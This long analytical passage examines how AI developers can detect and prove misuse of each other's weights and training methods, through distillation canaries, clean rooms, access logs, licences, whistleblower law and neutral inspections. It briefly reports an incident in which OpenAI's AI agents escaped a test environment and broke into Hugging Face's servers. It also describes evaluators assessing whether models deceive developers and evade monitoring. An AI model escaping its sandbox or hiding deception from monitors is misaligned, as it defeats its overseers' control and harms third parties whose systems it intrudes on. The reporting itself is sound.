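The teacher's owner may be able to get around this problem because it has the logs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so Claude would usually give a different answer if asked the same question again. Anthropic could therefore use the answers it sent to a suspicious account as canaries. For each question, it could have the same version of Claude write 99 new answers, then rank all 100 by how easily the suspect model predicts them. If that model never trained on the answers Anthropic sent, they should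 be no easier to predict than the new ones, and each would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If they consistently ranked near the top, Anthropic would have evidence linking the traffic in its logs to the training of that model.

Anthropic's February post doesn't report such a test. The test would be easiest to run on models with public weights, such as Moonshot's Kimi models. Anthropic would have to prove that its logs were genuine and that the answers hadn't been published elsewhere. Training might leave too weak a trace to find if the developer rewrote the answers first.

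### The accusers' own training data

Critics point out that the accusers also trained their models on other people's work, often without permission. The New York Times and some book authors have sued OpenAI for training on their writing. Fortune (2026) presented Anthropic's complaint partly as a question of where "industry standard practice begins".

This criticism is a weak legal defence. If Moonshot agreed to Anthropic's terms and broke them, any wrong Anthropic had done to somebody else would not excuse the breach. Collecting public web pages is also different from opening thousands of accounts under false names. But the criticism does affect how much sympathy the accusers can expect from courts and governments, and it is awkward for a company to defend its own training on text as fair while calling a competitor's training theft.

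Rawat and colleagues describe the ancestry of modern models as deeply entangled, because so many have learned from one another's outputs, directly or through the web. When they tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the most likely teacher was DeepSeek-R1, and when they tested DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ both ranked near the top of the likely teachers. So if B's model writes a little like A's, B may have trained on A's outputs, on the outputs of a third company that had trained on A's, or on web pages written with either company's model.

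## Internal separation, access records and insider reports

Two models can resemble each other for several innocent reasons, so A and B will often argue about what happened inside B. B can prepare before anyone accuses it by limiting who sees A's secrets, keeping those people away from its own models and recording what they open. It will then have evidence to offer besides its word. These measures work much better for weights than for training methods, because an engineer can remember a method and take it elsewhere.

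### Separate teams and machines

B would begin by listing by name the people who need A's material to run the hosting service, perhaps 40 engineers. They would use accounts and machines that B's researchers can't access. B would also need a rule for transfers. An engineer leaving the hosting team might have to wait a year before joining the research group, by which time some of what they know would be out of date.

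Separating the teams does little good if the same executive manages both. An executive who knew about A's failed experiments could turn down a similar proposal from B's researchers, and B would then have used A's secret even though no file moved between the teams. A coding assistant that searches all of B's files might also show A's training settings to a researcher who never asked for them, so B would have to limit its AI tools' access to files as strictly as its employees' access.

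New hires can bring in other companies' secrets. B can have them sign a statement that they have brought no files, and keep them off closely overlapping projects for a few months. It can't safely ask them to list the secrets they know, because the list would disclose those secrets. An outside lawyer could collect the list instead and tell B only which projects each person should avoid. In the xAI case, Jimmy Fraiture said he had deleted xAI's files before he started at OpenAI. A dated report from an independent examiner would have been better evidence than his own account.

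### Clean rooms

The strictest form of separation is clean-room design, which comes from the software industry. One group examines an existing program and writes a specification of what it does. A lawyer checks that the specification contains none of the original code, and programmers who have had no contact with the first group then write a new program from the specification. Phoenix Technologies and American Megatrends used this method in the 1980s, when several companies wanted to sell computers that could run programs written for the IBM PC. These companies needed their own version of IBM's BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine and connects programs to the hardware, because IBM owned the copyright in its code.

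Clean rooms work against copyright claims because copyright protects code but not the function it performs, so a specification can lawfully describe that function. Trade secret law, however, can protect the idea itself. If B's hosting engineers wrote a specification of A's training method, even a reworded one, they would be giving the secret to the people who must not use it. A clean room for a training team would therefore have to block all information about A's confidential method, including the fact that a particular approach had worked. The team would have to rely on published papers and its own experiments.

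Those experiments would leave useful records. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes testing design choices on a "ladder" of eight model sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters (the weights a model uses for each token). In one comparison, the chosen layout could match an alternative's results with about 6% less computation and 27% less training time. The paper also credits public sources for many of its ideas, such as an arrangement of attention layers from Google's Gemma 3. With dated records like these, B could show a court how it arrived at its design.

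The records would not show why B's researchers chose to test those designs. A researcher who already knew from A's notes which design was best could test it alongside two weaker ones, and the records would look as though the tests had led to the discovery. B would also need the access list to show that the people who chose the experiments had never seen the notes.

A clean room can also help after a dispute has begun. In NEC v. Intel (1989), Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. NEC had an engineer write new microcode without access to Intel's. His version resembled the disputed code in some of the same places, and the court treated this as strong evidence that hardware constraints explained the similarities. B could give outside engineers the same public papers and a similar computing budget, then see whether they arrived at A's settings.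 This would be affordable for small models, but for a leading model it would mean paying for much of the research twice.

### What access records can show

An access log can record who opened a file, when, on which machine, and how much data they copied, which is sometimes enough to establish that a person took something. Biswamohan Pani, a chip designer, pleaded guilty in 2012 to wire fraud for downloading secret Intel documents in May and June 2008, around the time he moved to its rival AMD. Intel valued the documents at $200 million to $400 million, and Pani received a three-year prison sentence. The charges concerned what he took from Intel, so prosecutors didn't have to show that AMD had used any of it.

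Theft of weights is much easier to detect in logs than theft of training methods, because weight files are large. The base model for MAI-Thinking-1 has 962 billion weights, which would fill about 1.9 terabytes at two bytes each. If a host let only one gigabyte a day leave the machines holding such a model, a thief would need more than five years to copy it over the network. A one-page description of a training recipe takes up about three kilobytes and could leave under the same limit unnoticed.

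An engineer can steal confidential information without using the network, by photographing a screen, copying a few settings into a notebook, or explaining the idea to a colleague over lunch. B's system will record at most that the engineer opened a file. That record may not show whether a hosting engineer opened A's configuration file to fix a fault or to learn the settings, and the engineer will see them either way.

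A complete log with no unexplained copying is good evidence that A's weights stayed in authorized locations, but it provides very little evidence about A's methods. B keeps the log, so B could also alter it. Tamper-evident records can make later changes detectable, but they can't recover an event that B never logged.

### Residuals clauses

Some confidentiality agreements include a residuals clause, which lets the recipient use whatever its staff remember unaided after seeing the owner's information. These clauses commonly exclude anything memorised on purpose and grant no rights to the owner's patents or copyrights.

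Recipients have a reasonable argument for these clauses. A large technology company receives many partners' secrets, and its engineers can't sort their knowledge by where they learned it. Without the clause, one meeting with a partner might make an engineer a legal risk on every similar project, and the company would have to keep its best people away from either the partner or its own research.

For training methods, though, the exception can cover more than the rule does. An instruction such as "drop the lowest-scoring third of the web pages and save the mathematics for last" is easy to remember and could be very valuable. If B's engineer used it, A would have to prove that the engineer had copied it from a document or deliberately memorised it, and nobody can observe either from outside. The clause would barely affect the protection of A's weights, since no one can remember 962 billion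 numbers.

A could refuse the clause or list the methods it doesn't cover. Anyone at B who read the list would learn which of A's methods were the most valuable, so A would want few people there to read it.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI licence

The best-known licence that separates methods from models is Microsoft's with OpenAI. The contract is secret, but the companies have announced some of its terms. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, built the computers that trained its models and sold its products, so some of Microsoft's engineers needed to know how the algorithms worked. Albergotti (2024), in *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the new head of Microsoft's in-house AI group, had been examining the algorithms too. This was not improper, because Microsoft had rights to that technology, but it would be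 very hard to set up a clean room for a team whose leader had already seen OpenAI's code.

OpenAI (2025) announced revised terms with Microsoft on 28 October 2025. The terms defined research IP (intellectual property) as the "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", and included models meant only for research or internal use. Microsoft's rights to research IP would last through 2030 or until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

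The definition leaves out model architecture, weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft kept its rights to the weights and code despite their exclusion, and its licence for models and products ran through 2032. After 2030, its engineers might still be entitled to use OpenAI's fine-tuning code, but no longer entitled to use the confidential methods they could work out by reading it.

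The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which are limits tied to the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds, but said they were significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

The companies revised the deal again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) listed the new dates and payment terms but did not mention research methods or compute thresholds. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) gave more detail.

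| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Licence through 2032, not exclusive |
| Confidential research methods | Rights through 2030, or until a panel verified AGI | OpenAI is winding down transfers of frontier research, except what Microsoft needs to sell products |
| Effect of achieving AGI | Ended exclusivity and Microsoft's research rights | AGI clause removed |
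| Compute thresholds | Applied to models built with OpenAI's IP in pursuit of AGI | No announced change |

The AGI clause would have been difficult to apply, and removing it avoids that problem. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that one version reportedly defined AGI by OpenAI's ability to earn about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. A calendar date is much easier to enforce. However, the change makes the thresholds odd, since they were supposed to apply until someone declared AGI.

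OpenAI has ended most transfers of research, which also reduces its need to police Microsoft's use of future methods. But it can't take back what Microsoft's engineers already know, and it's unclear from the announcements how long they may keep using it. In 2024, Albergotti thought OpenAI was fairly relaxed about this because anything Microsoft saw would soon be obsolete. Such quick obsolescence is plausible for a particular setting or piece of code, but less so for a general technique used across several generations of models.

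### What each company could observe

OpenAI can inspect whatever Microsoft publishes. Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without distillation from other companies' models, and Suleyman told Semafor he refuses to allow such distillation. OpenAI could use the tests for traces of a teacher model to look for evidence against this. Neither statement rules out the use of OpenAI's research methods, to which Microsoft had a licence.

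The paper does list one component from OpenAI, the tokenizer o200k_base, which divides text into tokens. Microsoft's own tokenizers had given somewhat better results, but this one was easier to combine with its existing tools. OpenAI has published the tokenizer, so Microsoft's use of it is no sign of a breach. OpenAI's ideas could also have reached Microsoft through hiring, without the licence. Microsoft's superintelligence team includes people it hired from OpenAI, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*.

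Microsoft can see roughly how much computing OpenAI rents from it, but it can't easily tell whether OpenAI has handed over all the research the licence covers. In autumn 2024, Suleyman complained on a video call that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation of how its o1 model reasoned before answering, as Holmes reported in The Information. He knew to ask because OpenAI had announced o1, but Microsoft would not have known to ask about a withheld method it had never heard of.

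### Whether a compute limit is easier to check

A compute limit at least concerns something measurable. A common estimate for the number of operations in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The model makes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to learn from it. Microsoft AI reports 34.7 billion active parameters and 33.55 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations before reinforcement learning.

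OpenAI could make this estimate only because Microsoft published both numbers. Without them, it could still set an upper bound if it knew how many chips Microsoft had. Microsoft AI used about 8,000. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run would have taken about ten days, and the whole cluster could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Large clusters need buildings, electricity and purchase orders, which are harder to hide than an idea. But Suleyman declined to say how many chips the team had when Goldman and Kahn asked him, so OpenAI would need a contractual right to that information.

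The parties would also have to agree on what counts. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about 14 times the estimate for MAI-Thinking-1. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by dividing the work into stages. The law also directs the state's technology department to favour definitions that outsiders can verify when it recommends updates.

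OpenAI's October 2025 thresholds applied only if Microsoft had used OpenAI's IP, so if Microsoft trained a model above the limit, OpenAI would still have had to prove that Microsoft had used the IP. The previous contract avoided this problem by limiting the size of any model Microsoft could train, wherever the ideas came from. That limit was much easier to check, but it restricted research that had nothing to do with OpenAI. Suleyman called it "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

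A compute limit also permits any amount of misuse below it, and it grows weaker as methods improve. According to the earlier estimate from researchers at Epoch AI and MIT, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, two years after the parties signed, a developer could build a model under the limit that would have needed eight times as much computing power at signing. Using the owner's secret methods would let it build an even more powerful model under the same limit. A compute limit is therefore a reasonable way to restrict how powerful a recipient's models become, but a poor substitute for a ban on using particular ideas.

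### Reports from insiders

Someone inside B may know things that aren't in any log, such as what a manager said in a meeting or why the team abandoned an experiment. Strict separation makes such witnesses rarer. Researchers at B who have never seen A's recipe may not recognise it when a manager presents it as his own idea, and the hosting engineers, who would recognise it, don't see the research. The most useful witness is likely to be someone who knows both the recipe and the research, and that person may also be responsible for the breach.

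An engineer who reports misuse will usually have to reveal some of B's secrets to explain what happened. The Defend Trade Secrets Act grants immunity for confidential reports to officials and lawyers, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The provision, in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Someone who sues an employer for retaliation may also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case if they file any document containing it under seal.

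Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that does neither can still sue the employee for misappropriation, but it can't recover the extra damages or legal fees that the Act otherwise allows.

The protection doesn't excuse breaking into files the employee had no right to open. It refers only to liability under trade secret law, so B might still try to sue for breach of the employment contract. It also applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law. Deliberate theft of a trade secret qualifies because it is a federal crime, but an employee who reports that B ignored a licence term on a model with public weights is less clearly protected. The engineer also can't assume the protection covers a call to A's chief executive, who is neither an official nor, usually, a lawyer.

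SB 53 gives stronger protection to fewer people. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the largest models. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law's safety and transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, according to a California Legislature analysis.

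If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That is a much heavier burden than "more likely than not". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

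Most misuse of a rival's training method would fall outside SB 53, because it endangers the rival's profits rather than the public. Weights are partly covered, because large developers must publish how they protect their unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer and then follow what they published. A covered employee who reports that the company ignored its own safeguards would therefore be reporting a violation. This would help protect a developer's own weights, but perhaps not a rival's weights that it was only hosting. AGORA's text of SB 53 also preserves California's general whistleblower law, which applies to other employees.

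### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell a leak from legitimate work. In early October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report published by Scripps News, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers published a letter saying the way the company handled their dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

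Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, as The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reported.

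OpenAI rejected this. In a statement reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said they had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that they forgave mistakes made in good faith. They did not say what information the researchers had shared or with whom, saying they generally keep employment matters private.

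Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. If the researchers gave METR material that OpenAI had clearly told them to withhold, the company was enforcing an ordinary confidentiality obligation, but if they shared what the investigation required, it punished them for doing their jobs. The public record doesn't establish that any of them made a report that either statute protects. METR is neither a government body nor a law firm, and SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may report to. Staff who work with evaluators therefore depend largely on the company's own rules, so they need written permission specifying what they may share and who can approve an exception.

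## Inspection by a neutral third party

A has little reason to rely on logs that B keeps or interviews that B arranges, but both companies might accept the conclusion of a neutral expert they trust. A would give the expert its weights and training recipe, B would provide access to its models and development records, and the expert would compare them and report only a conclusion. If this works, A learns whether B broke its obligations, and neither company sees the other's material.

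### Setting up an inspection

The companies first have to agree on an expert. The expert must know how developers train leading models, and most people who do have worked for A, B or a competitor, or might want to. Each company could propose several names and strike out some of the other's, and an arbitration body could choose if nobody is left. Both companies could pay their share of the fee into a separate account in advance, so that neither could end the inspection by withholding payment.

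The expert needs more specific questions than "Did B use A's secrets?" For example, the expert could report whether B's released model descends from A's weights, whether anyone in B's research group had opened A's files before choosing the settings for the main training run, and how many of twelve listed features of A's training recipe also appear in B's. A should give the expert that list before the inspection begins. Otherwise, A could learn about one of B's methods during the dispute and then claim to have invented it.

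To answer the question about weights, the expert needs B's weight files and a computer that can run a lineage test. B might supply the wrong file, so the expert should also send some prompts to B's public service and check that the file gives matching results. The question about methods requires much more: training code, records of small experiments going back to the start of the project, internal messages and private interviews. The expert, not B, should choose which of these to examine.

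To protect B, the expert usually reads B's material on B's premises and takes away notes but no files. That can expose A, because B may be able to see what the expert searches for. For example, searching B's code for the number 0.0173 could tell B that this number matters to A. The computer the expert uses must therefore hide the expert's searches from B as well as B's files from A. Some kinds of secure hardware could help.

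Even a short report can reveal secrets. If A learns that eleven of its twelve features appear in B's recipe, it knows most of B's recipe. The companies could limit the report to "breach", "no breach found" or "could not determine" for each question. Without the third option, the expert may clear B merely because B's records are thin.

B should be able to respond to a finding before it becomes final, since it may know of a public paper that describes the same technique. But the expert can't ask B about a matching feature without revealing that A uses it too. One compromise is to discuss the finding only with B's outside lawyers, though they may not know enough about the technology to explain the match.

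The expert will also know both companies' methods after the inspection. An agreement can forbid them to advise any AI developer on training for a set period, such as two years, but an expert in demand will expect to be paid for that. A retired engineer or an academic might accept the restriction more readily, though their knowledge of current methods might be out of date.

IBM and Fujitsu used a neutral supervisor in the 1980s, after IBM accused Fujitsu of copying its operating systems. Two arbitrators set up a secured facility where a few Fujitsu engineers could read IBM's code. The engineers wrote down the information that Fujitsu's programs needed to work with IBM's, and an independent supervisor checked their notes before any reached Fujitsu's programmers. The supervisor was meant to prevent misuse, which is easier than reconstructing it afterwards. A and B could similarly have a neutral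 person check whatever passes from B's hosting team to its researchers.

### Waymo v. Uber

The best-known example of a neutral expert in a dispute over secret software comes from Waymo's lawsuit against Uber, filed in February 2017. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, said that Anthony Levandowski, one of its leading engineers, had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to start a company that Uber soon bought. That May, Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to let Waymo's outside lawyers and experts inspect Uber's continuing work on lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses), including source code, notes and emails. Uber also had to account for everyone who might have seen the downloaded files.

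Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, during the first week of the trial. Uber agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its self-driving hardware and software, and gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million (SiliconANGLE, *Expert finds Uber is still using Waymo self-driving car tech*, 2019). The settlement also provided for "the joint retention of an independent software expert" (Uber's securities filing) to check that Uber kept the agreement.

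In November 2019, Uber told investors that the expert had made "adverse findings as to certain functions in our autonomous vehicle software". According to passages quoted by Silicon UK, the findings were final and would "likely result in a license fee or in design changes". Uber warned that a redesign could take substantial time and resources and delay its products. Waymo said the findings further confirmed that Uber had misappropriated its software.

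Uber declined to add to the filing. It had not named the expert, identified the functions or explained how the expert compared the two companies' software. SiliconANGLE's headline, that Uber was "still using" Waymo's technology, is one reading of the findings. The expert might have found copied code, or new code that Uber's programmers wrote around an idea of Waymo's. The filing also leaves open whether the functions dated from before the settlement. The public learned that the findings existed from a list of business risks, which Uber had to publish because it had sold shares on the stock market that May.

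Even so, the case is good evidence that a neutral inspection can work. An expert hired by both companies made a final finding against one of them within 21 months, with financial consequences, and neither company had to publish its code. The expert also found a problem in an area that the lawsuit had barely covered, since the trial had mostly concerned lidar.

A would find it hard to get the same terms from B. Uber agreed to the expert after a year of litigation, when a jury was already hearing evidence about the downloads. B faces no such pressure and would have little reason to agree to an inspection. A's best chance to obtain an inspection right is therefore before it hands over the weights, while B still wants something from it. The comparison would also be harder, because B's finished model has no separate part that contains A's training method, whereas the functions of a self-driving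 program are usually in identifiable pieces of code that the owner can license or replace one at a time.

### Protective orders and isolated computers

If A's lawsuit reaches discovery, the court can make B produce its records under a protective order, which sets out who may see each side's secrets and how they may use them. The most sensitive documents are usually marked "attorneys' eyes only", which means that outside lawyers and approved outside experts can read them but the opposing company's managers and engineers can't. A's executives might therefore have to decide whether to settle when they haven't seen the evidence against B.

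The federal court for Northern California, which heard the Waymo and xAI cases, publishes a model order that gives source code further protection in disputes over highly sensitive technology. Under the order, reviewers read the code in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection. They may not copy it to another device, though they can ask for paper copies of limited portions. Their side must keep a record of who inspected it. Each side can object to the other's expert in advance. A lawyer who has seen the other side's confidential technology may not help write patents in the same field for two years.

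These rules protect secrets about as well as a neutral expert would, but each expert reading the code works for one side. A's expert will probably find the similarities important and B's will probably find them trivial. A judge or jury must then choose between them. US judges can appoint their own expert, but rarely do.

Copyright suits have extended this kind of inspection to AI training data. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors including Sarah Silverman agreed on rules for inspecting ChatGPT's training data. The authors' representatives would read it in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet access. They could take notes but could not bring in phones or copy the data.

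The New York Times and other newspapers used a different arrangement in their case against OpenAI in New York. OpenAI gave their experts two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger system, to search its training data for the newspapers' articles. On 14 November 2024, after the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original file names and folders, so the newspapers could no longer rely on it to show where their articles had gone. Their lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspapers had requested. Inspectors who work on the other side's computers need to keep their results where that side can't reach them.

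A year later, the magistrate judge in that case, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. She rejected OpenAI's offer to search them itself and produce only those that involved the newspapers' work, and the district judge upheld her order in January 2026. The same reasoning would help A if B proposed to search its own training records and hand over only what it considered relevant.

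These orders cover training data and conversations, not weights. The standard rules for source code would suit weights badly, because people can read printed code but can't learn anything from reading printed weights. A's expert would have to bring testing software into the locked room and run it on powerful chips. The protective order would need to specify that equipment and which results could leave the room. One similarity score per model reveals almost nothing about B's weights, but a full table of similarities for every layer might show how B designed its model. Access to training methods may also come late, as Apple found when it asked early for OpenAI's research records.

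### The evaluator arrangements of late 2026

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders inspect their unreleased models and internal records, although for a different purpose. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for safety but can't publish everything relevant, because some of it is dangerous or commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions", a role close to that of the neutral expert.

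Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

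OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported OpenAI's statement that, depending on the assessment, the evaluators would receive some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The terms differ by evaluator.

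| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Six people with employee-like access | Six people for four months | A team approved by OpenAI for six weeks |
| What they can see | Most internal systems | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and transcripts of earlier runs |
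| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything it considers technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to its intellectual property to share | Anything beyond the agreed material |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports, each stating what Apollo could not assess | Transluce controls the report but can't publish results on internal-only models |
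| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Anthropic's terms are more generous, but OpenAI's have some useful features. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and will give an unredacted copy of its findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a dispute between A and B, the unredacted copy could go to an arbitrator instead, who would see the evidence while A saw only the conclusion.

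Apollo's rules on interviews would be a serious problem in a dispute over training methods. The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* bar Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. If B's engineer told an expert that the team had copied A's recipe from memory, there might be no other evidence, and B could decline to confirm it.

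The announced assessments cover questions such as whether models deceive their developers, whether training encourages this, and whether monitoring would catch it. None covers whether a company has used another company's secrets. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic also keeps its model architecture from METR because evaluators may work for other companies, though it may share some of it when a question really requires it. An expert checking for misuse of A's methods would probably need that kind of information from the start.

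An evaluator might still come across misuse by accident, for example by finding a rival's name in a training script, but it probably couldn't tell the rival. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes earlier contracts that required evaluators to keep OpenAI's information in strict confidence and not to use it "in any way, commercially or otherwise" except to perform their services. A contract to inspect one developer on a rival's behalf would therefore need an express exception allowing the evaluator to report to the rival.

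### Pass or fail

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. To verify a disarmament treaty, they may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but a detailed measurement of its radiation would reveal the warhead's design. Their proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement inside a shielded box and shows the inspectors only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from the 1990s, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype.

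Some barriers check attributes. The box might turn green if it detects enough plutonium, in a mixture of isotopes that weapons use. Others compare the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a version in which the device never records the secret. Suppose that a beam of neutrons through the genuine warhead would add 700 counts to one detector and 450 to another. The owner secretly preloads the detectors with 300 and 550 counts. If the inspected warhead is identical, both detectors end at about 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. A fake would produce different totals. To stop the owner from loading false numbers that suit a fake, the inspectors choose at random which set of loaded detectors to use on the template and which on the inspected warhead.

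The owner worries that the device secretly records the measurement, and the inspectors worry that the owner has rigged it to show a passing result. One remedy is to build several identical devices, choose one at random for the inspection, and let the inspectors take others apart.

For copied weights, A and B could build something similar in software. A sealed program would load both models, run a lineage test they had agreed on, and display "related" or "unrelated". Both companies could read the program beforehand. They would still have to verify that the computer ran only that program and that B had supplied the right model.

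Training methods are much harder to check this way. A warhead is in front of the inspectors, but a training method was used in the past. A person has to judge whether one recipe is similar enough to another to count as copied, because nobody can write a simple rule for this, especially when both may draw on the same public papers. The light could turn red for an exact match of an unusual setting, but B could avoid this by changing the setting slightly.

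Pass-or-fail answers can also leak secrets if A may ask enough questions. With *n* yes-or-no answers, A can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities, so twenty answers are enough to pick out one value from about a million. A could ask whether B's learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights) was above some number, then halve the remaining range with each question. The companies should therefore agree on the full list of questions before the first answer.

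### Cost, leaks and control

Two specialists charging $800 an hour each for an eight-week inspection would cost about $510,000, roughly half of what OpenAI tried to recover for defending a case that never reached discovery. B's engineers would also lose time explaining their systems. Leading developers could easily afford this, but a small company whose licensed model had been misused might not be able to.

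The volume of records may be a bigger problem than the fee. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If the expert uses a commercial model to compare the two recipes, both also go to the company that runs it, which may well be a competitor of A or B, or even A or B itself.

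Secrets can also leak through the expert. METR holds confidential information from several competing developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits access even within the organisation (METR, 2026). METR's team at Anthropic works separately from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects.

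Attackers have targeted METR too. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reported that in March 2026, someone stole an access key for public models and used up $600,000 of free credits. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR doesn't believe that anyone obtained sensitive information in either incident, but METR (2026) called both near-misses. Attackers would have much less to steal from an expert who worked only on A's and B's own premises, though this restriction wouldn't protect what the expert remembers.

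Payment can influence an expert even without a bribe. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, and Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI offered to pay all its evaluators but never made payment depend on the result. Even so, an evaluator that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason not to upset the company. It helps if A and B pay the expert jointly, because an expert who favours B then risks losing A's future business.

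Whoever commissions an inspection may control who sees the report. Before buying Levandowski's company, Uber and its lawyers had a forensic firm, Stroz Friedberg, examine his devices. The firm found that he still had Google files. Uber fought to keep the report from Waymo, which obtained it only after an appeal court ruled in September 2017 that the report was not legally privileged. If B hires its own inspector, A should assume that B will share the report only if it clears B.

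A neutral expert can still reach the wrong conclusion if B chooses what to show. Apollo and OpenAI disagreed over this in early December 2026. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. He said it included records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how restrictive the limits are.

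The safety group Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, had also pointed out in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The same restriction would severely limit an inspection in a dispute over training methods, because a message such as "let's try what they did" may be the only record that B's researchers used A's idea.

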